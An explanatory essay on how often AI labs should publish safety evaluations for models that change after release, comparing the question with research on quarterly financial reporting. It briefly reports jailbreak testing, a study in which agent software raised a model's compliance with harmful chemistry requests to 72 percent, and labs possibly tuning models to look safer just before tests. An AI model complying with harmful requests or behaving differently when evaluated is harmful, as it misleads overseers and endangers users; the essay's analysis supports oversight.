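# How often AI labs should report safety evaluations for models that keep changing

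## What labs report about safety, and when

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, usually on the day a new model comes out. They then keep changing the model. Suppose a lab tests a model in January, retrains it in February and connects it to new tools in March. In April the public still has the January results, and nobody outside the lab can tell how well they describe the model now in use. Retesting after every change is difficult because a full round of safety tests takes weeks to run and write up, and labs often change their models sooner than that. So someone has to decide how often labs should report results and what should trigger a new report.

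On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress. It published the safety results 24 days later, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had written two new tests and ran them on both the new model and the previous version, from August. In conversations where the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the August version followed OpenAI's rules 27.3 percent of the time and the October version 92.6 percent. OpenAI built the test from cases its models were handling badly, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. The test did not exist yet when people were using ChatGPT in August and September, and OpenAI published the August version's score only after replacing that model.

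### What the tests measure and who reads them

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on that model's August update, describes a capability test with 350 questions about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. To see what a model tends to do, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and counted the flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as the model before it. Tests of safeguards often use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In one OpenAI test, an attacker has a fixed number of attempts and adjusts to each answer, and the model passes only if it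 withstands every attempt.

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools may later get more out of the same model. An old score can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, quotes a passage from OpenAI's policy on severe risks that treats scores as lower bounds.

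A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the document a lab publishes with a model release to describe the model and its test results. The card for GPT-6 Astra covers topics including training data, use of the model inside the company, harmful requests, teenage users, jailbreaks and the model's hacking ability. Cards have become much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in the card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in the one for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Labs also revise cards after release. OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's change log within four weeks, one of them to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. Labs sometimes publish shorter documents between cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates on a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna,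 for October 2026 alone.

Users read system cards, or read about them, to decide what they can trust a model with. Outside researchers try to work out how much of a card they could check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results relied on Anthropic's internal test methods or on settings the public cannot use. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, draws on cards to compare labs in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Governments sometimes learn the contents early. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company previewed the models' capabilities to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners.

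Rival labs can also use the results. METR quotes a safety policy from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Under this policy, G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that tests have definitively put below that threshold. An out-of-date result at one lab could therefore let another skip further testing.

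### How a model changes after release

A model already in use can change in three ways. The first is that the lab retrains its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. People are then no longer using the model the lab tested, and a change aimed at one behaviour can shift others. Most safety scores rose with ChatGPT's October update, for example, but the rate of made-up answers on a set of factual questions went from 49 to 52 percent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours, after automated checks that it has not got worse. At that pace, by the end of a two-week safety evaluation, the model tested would be up to 67 versions old.

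A lab can also change a model's standing instructions, its tools, or the safeguards that screen its answers without changing its weights. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four OpenAI models inside five software packages that turn a model into a scientific assistant, and sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests. On its own, GPT-5.2 complied with 2 percent of the requests at least once in three tries. It complied with 72 percent inside a package named DrugAgent, but inside another, STELLA, it complied with no more than it did on its own. DrugAgent made no difference to GPT-6 Luna's compliance with the same requests.

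*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found smaller changes in safety scores than Lee and colleagues did, in a much larger experiment with 60,112 scored evaluations of six models for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. Two kinds of surrounding software lowered the pooled safety score by less than a point. A third lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because it broke multiple-choice questions into pieces and lost the answer options. The results may differ partly because Gringras tested everyday failings, while Lee and colleagues tested plainly harmful requests. Neither effect could be predicted from the bare model's score, and both papers conclude that each configuration needs its own test.

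A lab's own tests can miss the harm caused by a small change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example from April 2026, when the company added an instruction to its coding product telling the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but a broader set of tests, which Anthropic ran while investigating users' complaints, showed a 3 percent drop. Those tests measured the quality of the work, not its safety, but safety tests can have similar gaps.

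Serving software runs a model's weights and delivers its answers. Outsiders are least likely to notice changes to this software, but such changes can affect safety. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Pape and colleagues kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and swapped only the serving program. The success rate of jailbreaks changed by 8.9 percentage points, partly because of default settings, which engineers can correct, and partly because of small numerical differences that come with running a model fast. Labs may also compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that safety results for the full version do not automatically carry over to a compressed one. Faults can also affect answers. In the worst hour of 31 August 2025, a routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet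 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), though users complained about poor answers, not unsafe ones.

A model's name may not show which version is running. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new version in ChatGPT and a July version in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Researchers who test a model over the internet have the same problem. The test records in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) contain the model name the experimenters requested, but nothing that identifies the exact version that answered.

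### When a report falls due

Under release-tied reporting, a lab must report when it releases a model. OpenAI, for example, published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day it released Astra. Under calendar reporting, a lab must report at fixed intervals, such as every January and July, regardless of what it has released in the meantime. Anthropic's Risk Reports, its periodic public assessments of the risks of all its models in scope, roughly follow this pattern. Under event-triggered reporting, a lab must report after a specified event, such as an incident or a material change, meaning a change large enough to alter a reader's judgement of the risk. For example, a lab would have to report when it first let an existing model run code unattended, even if no scheduled report was due. These rules can also be combined, as they are in the European code of practice for AI.

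A lab could keep to any of the testing timetables in the policies that METR compared in December 2025 without publishing anything. Naver, a Korean company, aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, and Microsoft at least every six. Google DeepMind promised a new assessment when a model had gained meaningful new capabilities.

The obvious reason to want frequent reports is timeliness, meaning how old the information is when somebody relies on it. Each report describes the state of affairs on a particular day, its coverage date, and is published later. Suppose a lab reports every six months and takes one month to write up each report. Its latest report is one month out of date when it appears and seven months out of date just before the next one, for an average of four. Reporting every three months lowers the average to two and a half months, and reporting monthly lowers it to one and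 a half. However often the lab reports, the average can't fall below the one month needed for writing up. Each extra report therefore improves timeliness by less than the one before, but takes about as much work unless the lab shortens its tests.

Labs can game every one of these rules. A lab that knows when a report is due can make its model more cautious just before the tests and less cautious afterwards, a practice known in accounting as window dressing. If only a release makes a report due, a lab can call a large change an update. If a material change makes one due, the lab will often judge what is material. Labs can also manipulate test scores. OpenAI notes that long answers can raise scores on health tests without being more useful, so it corrects for length; the correction lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one such test from 56.6 to 54.0. A lab that has to show progress every few months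 has more reason to skip corrections like that. It also has more reason to put off slow safety work that would not show by the next report, which economists would call short-termism.

Safety scores are harder to compare when the tests change along with the model. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from older system cards with its latest ones, because its policies, test questions and grading have all changed. It often has good reason to change its tests. For example, it retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads, because recent models passed almost everything in them. But changing the method can affect scores as much as changing the model. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open form, each with its own way of scoring, changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points.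 By comparison, when OpenAI reported on ChatGPT's October update, scores changed by less than nine points in ten of the eleven older categories of disallowed content. When labs report more often, the model will usually have changed less between reports, so a change of method can more easily outweigh the change in the model.

### Why company accounts are a useful comparison

Economists have spent decades studying how often companies should publish their accounts, which is a similar problem. Managers know more about their firm than shareholders do, just as a lab knows more about its model than readers of the card do. Both accounts and evaluations take effort to prepare. Governments have also changed how often companies must report. The United States moved listed companies from annual to quarterly accounts between 1934 and 1970, and Britain and the European Union later cut back their own requirements.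 Researchers can compare firms before and after such a change, or firms that had to follow the new rule with firms that did not. Few such comparisons are possible for AI labs, because they have not published safety results for long and have mostly chosen their own timetables.

The main difference between financial accounts and safety reports is that accounts summarise money under shared rules, while safety reports summarise uncertain tests that each lab largely designs for itself. A shareholder can learn something by comparing this quarter's profit with the last quarter's or a competitor's, even if both figures look better than they should. Two labs' jailbreak scores are harder to compare because they may come from different attacks, graders and definitions of harm. Labs also disagree on what to include. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that technical categories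 appeared in more than 90 percent of them, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. Evidence from accounting is therefore a better guide to how people behave as a reporting date approaches than to how much readers will learn from another safety report.

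## The United States moves from annual to quarterly accounts, 1934 to 1970

American companies moved from yearly to quarterly accounts at different times. Some were reporting every quarter in the 1920s, while others did so only when the government made them in 1970. Economists have used these different dates to study what happens when a company has to report more often than it chose to. Such companies invested less, and they seem to have cut mostly projects that were slow to pay off. But their shareholders gained something, because frequent reports appear to have made it cheaper for companies to raise money.

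### How the rules changed

Stock exchanges set the first rules. The New York Stock Exchange began asking companies for annual accounts in 1900, and by 1910 most companies published them. In 1923 it required newly listed companies to publish quarterly accounts, and later in the decade it asked those already listed to agree to do the same. By the mid-1950s about 90 percent of its active domestic companies published quarterly accounts, according to Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*. The American Stock Exchange and the regional exchanges waited longer because they feared that companies would leave to avoid the extra work and let dealers trade their shares outside any exchange. In 1962 they began requiring quarterly accounts from newly listed companies and pressing the others to follow.

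The federal government moved more slowly than New York. Kraft and colleagues date the annual requirement to 1934, when Congress passed the law that gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) its powers over company reports. The SEC adopted the annual form, the 10-K, in December 1935, according to the history in its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). From 1936 companies also had to file a separate report, the 8-K, after certain material events. American companies have therefore had to report both on a schedule and after certain events since almost the start of federal reporting.

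The SEC then changed its mind several times. In 1946 it made certain companies report their sales every quarter. In 1952 it proposed that they report quarterly profits too, but it never adopted the proposal, and in 1953 it dropped the quarterly requirement. In 1955 it introduced a half-yearly report, due 45 days after the half-year ended. The report contained a few lines from the income statement, such as sales and profit before and after tax, but no detailed balance sheet. In 1969 an SEC review led by Commissioner Francis Wheat recommended regular quarterly reports, and in October 1970 the SEC adopted Form 10-Q, which companies still use. They file three a year, and the annual report covers the remaining quarter. The SEC left that timetable alone until 2026, when it proposed letting companies return to half-yearly reports.

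How often a company reported in these years therefore depended partly on where its shares traded. Two manufacturers of the same size might have started quarterly accounts forty years apart because one was listed in New York and the other on a regional exchange.

### How frequent reports can discourage good investments

Shareholders who sell after a few months don't by themselves discourage managers from planning years ahead, though people often blame them for short-termism. Froot, Perold and Stein (1992) explain why in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*. When a company starts a good five-year project, its share price should rise as soon as investors understand the project, so even a shareholder who sells next month benefits.

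Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, built the best-known model of how investors' inability to understand a project leads to short-termism. The model requires two conditions. Managers must care about today's share price, perhaps because their pay depends on it or because a low price would invite a takeover. Investors must also be unable to tell spending that will pay off later from spending that never will. When such investors see a weak half-year, they can't tell whether the company is building something valuable or getting into trouble. They may mark its shares down, and a manager who expects this may never start the project.

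To see why reporting frequency matters, suppose a manager can start one of two projects in January, at the same cost. The quick project earns 5 in each half of the year, for a total of 10. The slow project is better, earning nothing by June but 14 by December. The company reports in June and December. Investors cannot see which project the manager chose, so in June they estimate the year's earnings by doubling the half-year figure and price the company accordingly.

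| Project | Price in June | Price in December | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow | 0 | 14 | 14(1 − *w*) |

The manager puts a weight *w*, from 0 to 1, on the June price and the rest on the December price. The quick project is worth 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*), which is 10 whatever *w* is. The slow project is worth nothing in June, so its weighted value is 14(1 − *w*). The manager picks the slow project only if 14(1 − *w*) is more than 10, so *w* must be below 2/7, or about 0.29. A manager who puts 30 percent of the weight on the June price will choose the quick project, even though it is the worse one.

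Without the June report, investors learn nothing in June, so the June price is the same for both projects and the manager can't raise it by choosing the quick one. Only the December price depends on her choice, so she picks the slow project unless she cares only about the June price. She also picks the slow project if the June report stays but investors can see which project she chose, because they will then price the company at 14 in June. The June report does harm only when investors see the half-year figure but not the project behind it.

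The example is simplified, because investors who doubled every June figure would soon notice that managers were taking advantage of them. In Stein's model, investors know that managers will favour quick earnings and allow for it, yet managers still have reason to favour them. If investors expect every manager to pick the quick project, they will read a June figure of 0 as a sign of a failing business, and any manager who picked the slow project will suffer for it. If investors instead trust every manager to pick the slow project, a June figure of 5 will look like a sign of an unusually strong business, and each manager will be tempted to produce one. Managers and shareholders would both be better off if managers could commit to slow projects, but investors have no reason to believe such a promise. Kraft and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what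 is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012) includes reporting frequency in a model of this kind. Business conditions are either good or bad, and nobody knows which, but the manager gets a private hint. She then decides whether to invest and, if so, whether to choose a quick or a slow project. Investors can see that she has invested, and how much, but not the hint or the type of project. Some shareholders will have to sell early and others can wait. The chance of having to sell early corresponds to *w*.

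This manager has no bonus to protect and no career worries, and does whatever is best on average for the company's current shareholders. She still picks the quick project if reports are frequent and enough shareholders are likely to sell early, but she never picks it if reports are infrequent. Gigler and colleagues argue that the company can't solve this problem by paying her for long-run results. Once such a contract had reassured potential buyers, the current shareholders would want her to choose the quick project and would undo the contract.

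In the same model, some reporting is better than none. Without reports, the share price can't reflect how an investment turns out, so investors have to treat all investing companies alike. Whatever the manager's hint, the company always invests if investment is a good bet on average and never invests if it is a bad one. Infrequent reports fix much of this, but the manager still starts some projects that she expects to lose money, because investors will for a while mistake her company for one with better prospects.

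Frequent reports reveal such mistakes sooner. If shareholders are patient enough that the manager keeps choosing slow projects even when she reports often, frequent reporting is better because she starts fewer bad ones. If they are impatient, she switches to quick projects, though she may also start fewer bad ones. Which effect is larger depends on the values used in the model, so it gives no general answer to how often companies should report. The model also relies on some convenient assumptions, such as that bad business conditions hurt quick and slow projects equally.

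There is some evidence that managers behave in this way. Gigler and colleagues cite a 2005 laboratory experiment by Bhojraj and Libby, in which experienced financial managers from listed companies made investment choices. The managers became short-sighted when they faced both frequent reports and strong pressure from the share price. The SEC cites a 2005 survey of 400 executives, 78 percent of whom said they would give up at least a little long-term value to make their earnings look smoother. Neither study can show how much investment real companies lost when they had to report more often, so economists have looked at the years before 1970 to find out.

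### What happened to investment

Kraft and colleagues found 545 cases in which a company had to start reporting more often, because of the SEC's 1955 or 1970 rule or pressure from the American Stock Exchange around 1962. They paired each company with one of similar size in the same broad industry that already reported quarterly. They then compared how much the two invested in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, in the five years before the change and the five years after.

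Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares a company both with its own past and with other companies, to avoid mistaking a recession or a lasting difference between companies for the effect of the new rule. Suppose the companies that had to change cut their investment from 10 percent of assets to 8 percent, while their partners went from 8.5 percent to 8.2 percent. The partners' fall of 0.3 points is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the first group's fall of 2 points leaves a fall of 1.7 points as the estimated effect of the new rule.

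Kraft and colleagues did this with a regression, which in words looks like this:

investment = company effect + state-and-year effect + *a* × after + *b* × (forced × after) + other factors + error

"After" is 1 in the years after the change and 0 before it. "Forced" is 1 for companies that had to change and 0 for their partners. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the state-and-year effect removes yearly changes in business conditions in the state where each company had its headquarters. The other factors include size, profits, cash, debt and opportunities for growth. The key number is *b*, the extra change in investment at the companies that had to report more often.

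Capital spending at those companies fell by 1.9 percent of total assets relative to their partners. The average company in the wider sample, which includes those that changed voluntarily, spent 8.6 percent of its assets on capital each year, so the fall was more than a fifth of normal capital spending. A broader measure, which also adds assets gained through mergers and subtracts assets sold, fell by 1.5 percent. Leaving the other factors out of the regression hardly changed the estimates.

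The fall was about as large in the third to fifth years after the change as in the first two. If companies had only put off projects until after a few awkward reports, they would have caught up by then.

Before the change, the companies that later had to report more often were investing more than their partners, by about 1.4 percent of assets. Afterwards there was no detectable difference. That fits the theory, because the partners were already under quarterly pressure. It would also fit if companies that had been investing unusually heavily were just returning to normal. Kraft and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt this. Investment in the two groups moved in parallel in the two years before the change. And when they chose partners that had also been investing at similar rates before the change, the estimated falls were still 1.8 and 1.5 percent.

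Kraft and colleagues treated companies that went quarterly in the three years before the 1970 rule as forced to change, on the grounds that they could see it coming, but some of these companies may have wanted to change anyway. The result held under two stricter definitions, one excluding the American Stock Exchange cases and the other excluding the early movers. The estimates ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 percent.

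A fall in investment is not necessarily bad for shareholders. Managers sometimes spend money on projects that make a company bigger but not more profitable, and frequent reporting could have stopped this. Kraft and colleagues therefore tried to distinguish short-termism from this healthier discipline.

Companies performed worse after the change, whereas cutting waste should have let them produce as much as before with fewer assets. In the third to fifth years, their return on assets (profit divided by total assets) was down 1.4 percentage points relative to their partners. Sales growth was down 4.9 points in the first two years and 5.8 points in the next three. Sales per dollar of assets also fell. Several of these estimates are statistically weak, and they would not be convincing alone.

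A comparison between industries is more persuasive evidence of short-termism. Kraft and colleagues estimated how quickly investment pays off in each industry by relating companies' operating income to what they had invested in each of the previous six years. On average, about 26 percent of the six-year income from an investment came in the first year. Companies that had to report more often cut investment by about 3 percent of assets in industries where the money came back slowly, but made no significant cut where it came back quickly. Short-termism would produce this pattern, whereas discipline would do so only if most of the waste happened to be in the slow industries. Kraft and colleagues also found no change in cash, inventory or money owed by customers, all of which turn into earnings fairly soon.

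The study offers little evidence on research, which matters most for a comparison with AI labs. More than 80 percent of the observations had no figure for research spending, and the accounting rules of the time let companies record part of that spending as an asset. The data also lacked managers' pay, so Kraft and colleagues could not check whether investment fell further at companies whose managers had more reason to care about the share price. A later study by Fu and others provides some of the missing evidence on research. According to the SEC's summary of their work from 2020, companies that reported more often in the same period also produced less innovation.

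The American evidence is also old. Kraft and colleagues argue that managers and investors have become more concerned with short-term prices since 1970, so the effect could be larger today. The SEC is more cautious about applying the evidence today, because technology and the kinds of people who own shares have changed a lot since then, and because studies of later rule changes in Britain and Singapore found little effect on investment. The American evidence shows that frequent reports can discourage investments that are slow to pay off, but not that they always will.

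### What shareholders gained

Frequent reports can also benefit shareholders, even those of companies that didn't want to publish them. In a 2012 paper, which the SEC summarises, Fu, Kraft and Zhang studied American companies from 1951 to 1973. Companies that reported more often had a lower cost of equity, which is the return that shareholders demand for holding a company's shares. A lower cost of equity lets a company raise money more cheaply. The result was similar for companies that had been made to report more often.

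They also found a smaller gap between what well-informed and poorly informed traders knew. One sign of this gap is the difference between a dealer's buying and selling prices for a share, which dealers widen when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. Stoumbos (2023) found that the gap between traders grows steadily after a company announces its earnings and shrinks at the next announcement. In the second half of each six-month period, the gap is therefore wider at companies that report half-yearly than at those that report quarterly.

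In 2007, Butler, Kraft and Weiss examined whether frequent reports also got news about earnings into share prices sooner, using 28,824 observations of how often companies reported between 1950 and 1973. Prices did reflect earnings sooner among companies that chose to report more often, but the researchers found no significant improvement among those that switched to quarterly reporting because of the 1970 rule.

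The difference probably depends on which companies volunteer. Those that choose to publish quarterly accounts may have more news, and may start talking to investors more openly in other ways at the same time, while those that publish reluctantly may have little to add, or investors may have already heard their news. In a modern study that the SEC cites, share prices moved when companies filed quarterly reports only if they hadn't already announced their earnings.

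The findings on the cost of equity and on timeliness can both be true. Well-informed traders may already have been moving prices before the quarterly report came out. Other investors would then learn from the report what those traders already knew, which would make the market fairer and shares safer to hold without making prices reflect the news much sooner.

Kraft and colleagues explain why companies would invest less even though raising money had become cheaper. Frequent reports lower the return that investors want for taking a given risk, which should encourage investment, but they also lead investors to underestimate projects that start badly. The fall of 1.5 to 1.9 percent is the net result, so the second effect was stronger for investment in fixed assets. This does not show that shareholders lost overall, because they also gained from cheaper trading and better information. The SEC,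 which had all these studies, wrote in 2026 that the best reporting frequency was unclear and might differ from company to company.

### When this could happen at an AI lab

Gigler and colleagues end their paper by comparing frequent financial reporting to judging research too early, which they say research organisations know to be a mistake. The comparison extends naturally to AI labs, which are partly research organisations, but frequent safety reports would cause short-termism at a lab only under certain conditions.

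Somebody who decides what the safety staff work on has to care how the lab will look in the next report. The pressure could come from a share price, but also from customers who compare scores, a regulator, or managers who don't want to trail a rival. If nobody outside the lab acts on its reports, *w* is close to zero and the only drawback of frequent reporting is the work it takes. But readers who ignore good scores will also ignore bad ones, so the reports will do little to discipline the lab.

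Readers must also be unable to tell slow research from a lack of progress, which seems likely. If the share of jailbreaks that a model withstands has not changed since the last report, the safety team may have spent the time on something better, or it may have made no progress. The lab can describe its research, but a lab that had made no progress could write much the same description.

Finally, quick and slow work have to compete for the same people or computing power. If a lab has a long-term research team whose budget doesn't depend on the next set of scores, it could report every month without putting that team's work at risk.

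Suppose all this holds, and a safety team has six months. It could collect the jailbreaks that worked in the last evaluation and train the model to refuse them, which would raise the score by the next report. Or it could study why jailbreaks work on the model at all, which might protect it against attacks nobody has tried yet. This second project is slower, improves no score this quarter and perhaps none for a year, and may fail. Some useful slow work, such as replacing a test the model nearly always passes with a harder one, would even make the scores look worse for a while.

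Whether a project counts as slow depends on the reporting interval. Safety research that takes four months can fit between two half-yearly reports, but a lab that reports every month would have to publish three or four reports before the research had results. A sensible interval therefore depends partly on how long a lab's most valuable safety projects take, which outsiders usually don't know.

The pressure may be weaker at a lab than at a listed company. Profit is a single figure for the whole business, and spending on a slow project can reduce it immediately. A safety report has no such total, so slow research doesn't worsen a jailbreak score. The lab only misses the improvement it could have made with the same effort. The pressure also depends on how people use the scores. If a regulator only checks whether a model is below a danger threshold, a lab well below it gains little from a slightly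 better result, while a lab close to it has a strong reason to pursue quick improvements.

Butler and colleagues' finding about volunteers should caution anyone who wants to make frequent safety reports compulsory. Some labs already choose to publish updates between system cards. Even if readers find those updates useful, they might learn less from a lab that published them only because it had to.

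The theory also suggests a way to report often with less harm. In the model of Gigler and colleagues, frequent reports cause no short-termism when investors know everything the manager knows, including which project she chose. A lab can't publish everything about its safety research, and some of it would help attackers. But it could let outside reviewers examine the slow projects and say publicly whether the work is real and worth continuing. Readers would then have a reason not to treat an unchanged score as a failure.

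## Countries that cut back: Britain, the European Union, Singapore and the American proposal of 2026

Britain, the European Union and Singapore all introduced some form of quarterly reporting in the 2000s, and all later dropped it for most companies. Their reforms provide newer evidence than the American changes of 1934 to 1970, and less reason to worry that frequent reporting reduces investment. Economists have found no clear sign that quarterly requirements did so in Britain or Singapore, but they have found that investors misjudge companies that report only twice a year. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting each American company choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports, which would require investors to compare companies that report on different timetables.

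### Europe's short updates

In 2004 the EU considered requiring quarterly accounts, but instead required listed companies to publish an interim management statement between their half-yearly accounts. The statement had to explain the main events and transactions of the period and describe the company's position and performance in general terms, but it did not have to include sales or profit figures. The EU abolished this requirement in 2013, citing the cost of preparing the statements and the risk of short-termism, according to Kim (2022), *Mandatory reporting frequency, informed trading, and corporate myopia*.

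Britain introduced the requirement in 2007 and removed it in 2014, so researchers could examine the effects of both changes. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal did this in a 2017 study for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. According to the SEC's summary, they found that the 2007 rule had no statistically significant effect on how much companies invested. They also found that many companies' updates gave no sales or earnings figures.

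By the end of 2015, fewer than 10 percent of companies had given up quarterly updates, though the law now let them. The updates may have done companies little harm, but some may have kept publishing only because they feared that investors would take silence for bad news. They also had analyst coverage to consider. More analysts followed British companies after the 2007 rule came in. Companies that stopped after 2014 and published nothing in place of the updates lost some of that coverage, though analysts may already have been losing interest in some of them.

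A company can also keep its reporting dates but publish less each time. Bornemann and colleagues, whom the SEC cites, studied companies in the top segment of the Austrian stock market after quarterly reporting became voluntary. Only a few stopped reporting quarterly, but most left out the notes, which explain how a company arrived at its figures. An AI lab could similarly publish scores on schedule without saying how it ran the tests.

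### Why the European results differ from the American ones

American companies had to publish figures, whereas British companies only had to publish a description. According to the theory of short-termism, managers avoid slow projects because a low half-year figure would bring down the share price. A statement that trading was "in line with expectations" gives investors no such figure, so managers have less to gain from a quick project. The theory would therefore predict the British result for updates of this kind, but the result is little evidence of how quarterly accounts would have affected the same companies.

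An AI lab could publish similar updates between full safety evaluations. Each month it could list changes to its models and known incidents, and say whether it still stood by its last assessment. This would take much less work than a full evaluation and would not give the safety team a new score to optimize for. But readers could not use these updates to tell whether a model had become safer since the last report, or whether it was safer than a rival's.

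Even light reporting requirements can affect how managers run a company. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Ernstberger and colleagues, 2017) studied European companies that had to move from half-yearly to quarterly reports. These companies more often changed how they operated to improve their reported results, a practice accountants call real activities manipulation. Some cut easily adjusted spending, such as advertising, and others made more goods than they needed.

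A factory can raise its reported profit by making more goods than it sells, because accountants spread its fixed costs over every unit it makes. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of £1 million a quarter and sells 10,000 units. If it makes 10,000, accountants assign £100 of fixed cost to each unit and deduct the full £1 million from that quarter's sales. If it makes 12,500, they assign £80 to each unit, deduct £800,000 for the units sold, and record the other £200,000 as part of the value of unsold stock. The accounts are accurate and show £200,000 more profit, but the manager has made a worse decision to achieve this, because the company has sold nothing more and has to store 2,500 extra units.

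This finding is compatible with the British one because reporting pressure could affect daily operations without showing up in total investment. A manager can cut advertising or speed up a production line within weeks and reverse the decision after the report, while a plan to build a factory is harder to change. In their updates, some European companies also included figures that the law did not require, which gave their managers a target to meet.

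Abolishing the updates does not seem to have ended short-termism. Kim cites a 2022 study by Witte and colleagues, who found that it persisted after European companies returned to half-yearly reports. Kim's own model may explain why. In the model of Gigler and colleagues, investors learn about a company's early results only from its reports, so reporting less often removes the temptation to favour quick projects. Kim adds investors who can pay to find out how the company is doing, as some real investors do by buying satellite images of retailers. When such investors trade on what they learn, they move the share price even if the company has published nothing.

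A simplified version of the model shows why this matters. As before, *w* is the weight that a manager puts on the early share price. Let *b* be how much that price rises when early earnings rise by 1. An extra 1 of late earnings raises only the late price, so the manager values it at 1 − *w*. An extra 1 of early earnings raises the late price by 1 and the early price by *b*, so she values it at (1 − *w*) + *wb*. Dividing the second value by the first gives the worth of early earnings relative to late ones:

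1 + *wb*/(1 − *w*)

If *b* is zero, the manager values early and late earnings equally. If *w* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, she values early earnings about 21 percent more than late ones. Without a report, *b* would fall to zero only if nobody else found out how the company was doing. In practice, private research becomes more valuable when there is no report, so more investors pay for it. If their trading pushed *b* up to 0.6, she would value early earnings about 26 percent more, and reporting less often would make short-termism worse. In Kim's model this can happen when the company's reports are unreliable, because such reports have little effect on the price even when they are published.

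Safety evaluations are often unreliable in this sense, and outsiders can test any model they can use. If labs published official results less often, customers and journalists would probably pay more attention to outside tests, and safety staff could still feel pressure to look good quickly. Outsiders cannot test models that a lab uses only internally, so the lab's own reports on them are much harder to replace.

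### What investors do when a company is silent

When a company reports only twice a year, investors look for clues elsewhere, such as in the results of other companies in its industry. In *The Dark Side of Low Financial Reporting Frequency* (2020), Arif and De George studied how well this works by looking at how the share prices of half-yearly reporters outside the United States responded when large American companies in the same industry announced earnings. The American companies reported every quarter, so some of their announcements came in periods when the half-yearly reporters also published results and others in periods when they did not. This allowed a comparison of how the same companies' share prices responded with and without fresh results of their own.

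Share prices were almost twice as sensitive to the American news in periods without a report. For example, if good news from an American carmaker normally raised a foreign carmaker's shares by 1 percent, it would raise them by nearly 2 percent in a quarter without a report.

A stronger response can be reasonable, because someone who knows less about a company should rely more on news about similar ones. But Arif and De George found that investors had read too much into the American news, since prices tended to move back when the half-yearly companies published their own results. Anyone who bought shares after good news, or sold them after bad, had often traded at the wrong price. The SEC quotes their conclusion that investors could not make up for the lost information.

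When companies report less often, shareholders can also be slower to notice and stop bad management. The SEC cites 2018 evidence from Downar and colleagues suggesting that shareholders are better able to stop managers misusing a company's resources when it reports more often. Filip and colleagues studied 49 countries and found that analysts forecast earnings more accurately where quarterly reporting was compulsory, especially where information was otherwise hard to get, though these differences between countries may have other causes. In a 2022 review of research on interim reporting, Kajüter and colleagues found that investors considered the reports useful, but found no clear evidence that more frequent reports brought large benefits such as easier trading.

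People who follow AI could make the same mistake as the investors in Arif and De George's study. If one lab reports that its new model can help with cyberattacks and another has published nothing for five months, readers may assume that the second lab's model is just as dangerous, or that its safeguards are just as good. G42 applies similar reasoning in its safety policy, which treats a rival's test results as evidence about G42's own model. Readers may also take longer than investors to discover a mistake, because the second lab has no deadline for publishing comparable results.

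### Singapore: more reports from companies with warning signs

Singapore at first required quarterly reports only from companies with a market value above S$75 million, while smaller ones could report half-yearly. Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus used this threshold for a regression discontinuity study, *The Effect of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting on Firm Value* (2019). A company worth S$74 million should be much like one worth S$76 million, except that only the larger one had to report quarterly. If investment or value jumps at the threshold, the rule is the likely cause. This method works only if companies cannot easily choose their side of the threshold, and a company has limited control over its market value.

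According to the SEC's summary, quarterly reporting lowered the value of smaller companies without clearly improving the information investors had. Kajüter and colleagues found no sign that companies near the threshold became more short-sighted in their investments. The cost of preparing the reports may explain the loss, since it takes a larger share of a small company's profits. The results do not show whether quarterly reporting was worthwhile for Singapore's largest companies, because the method compares only companies close to the threshold.

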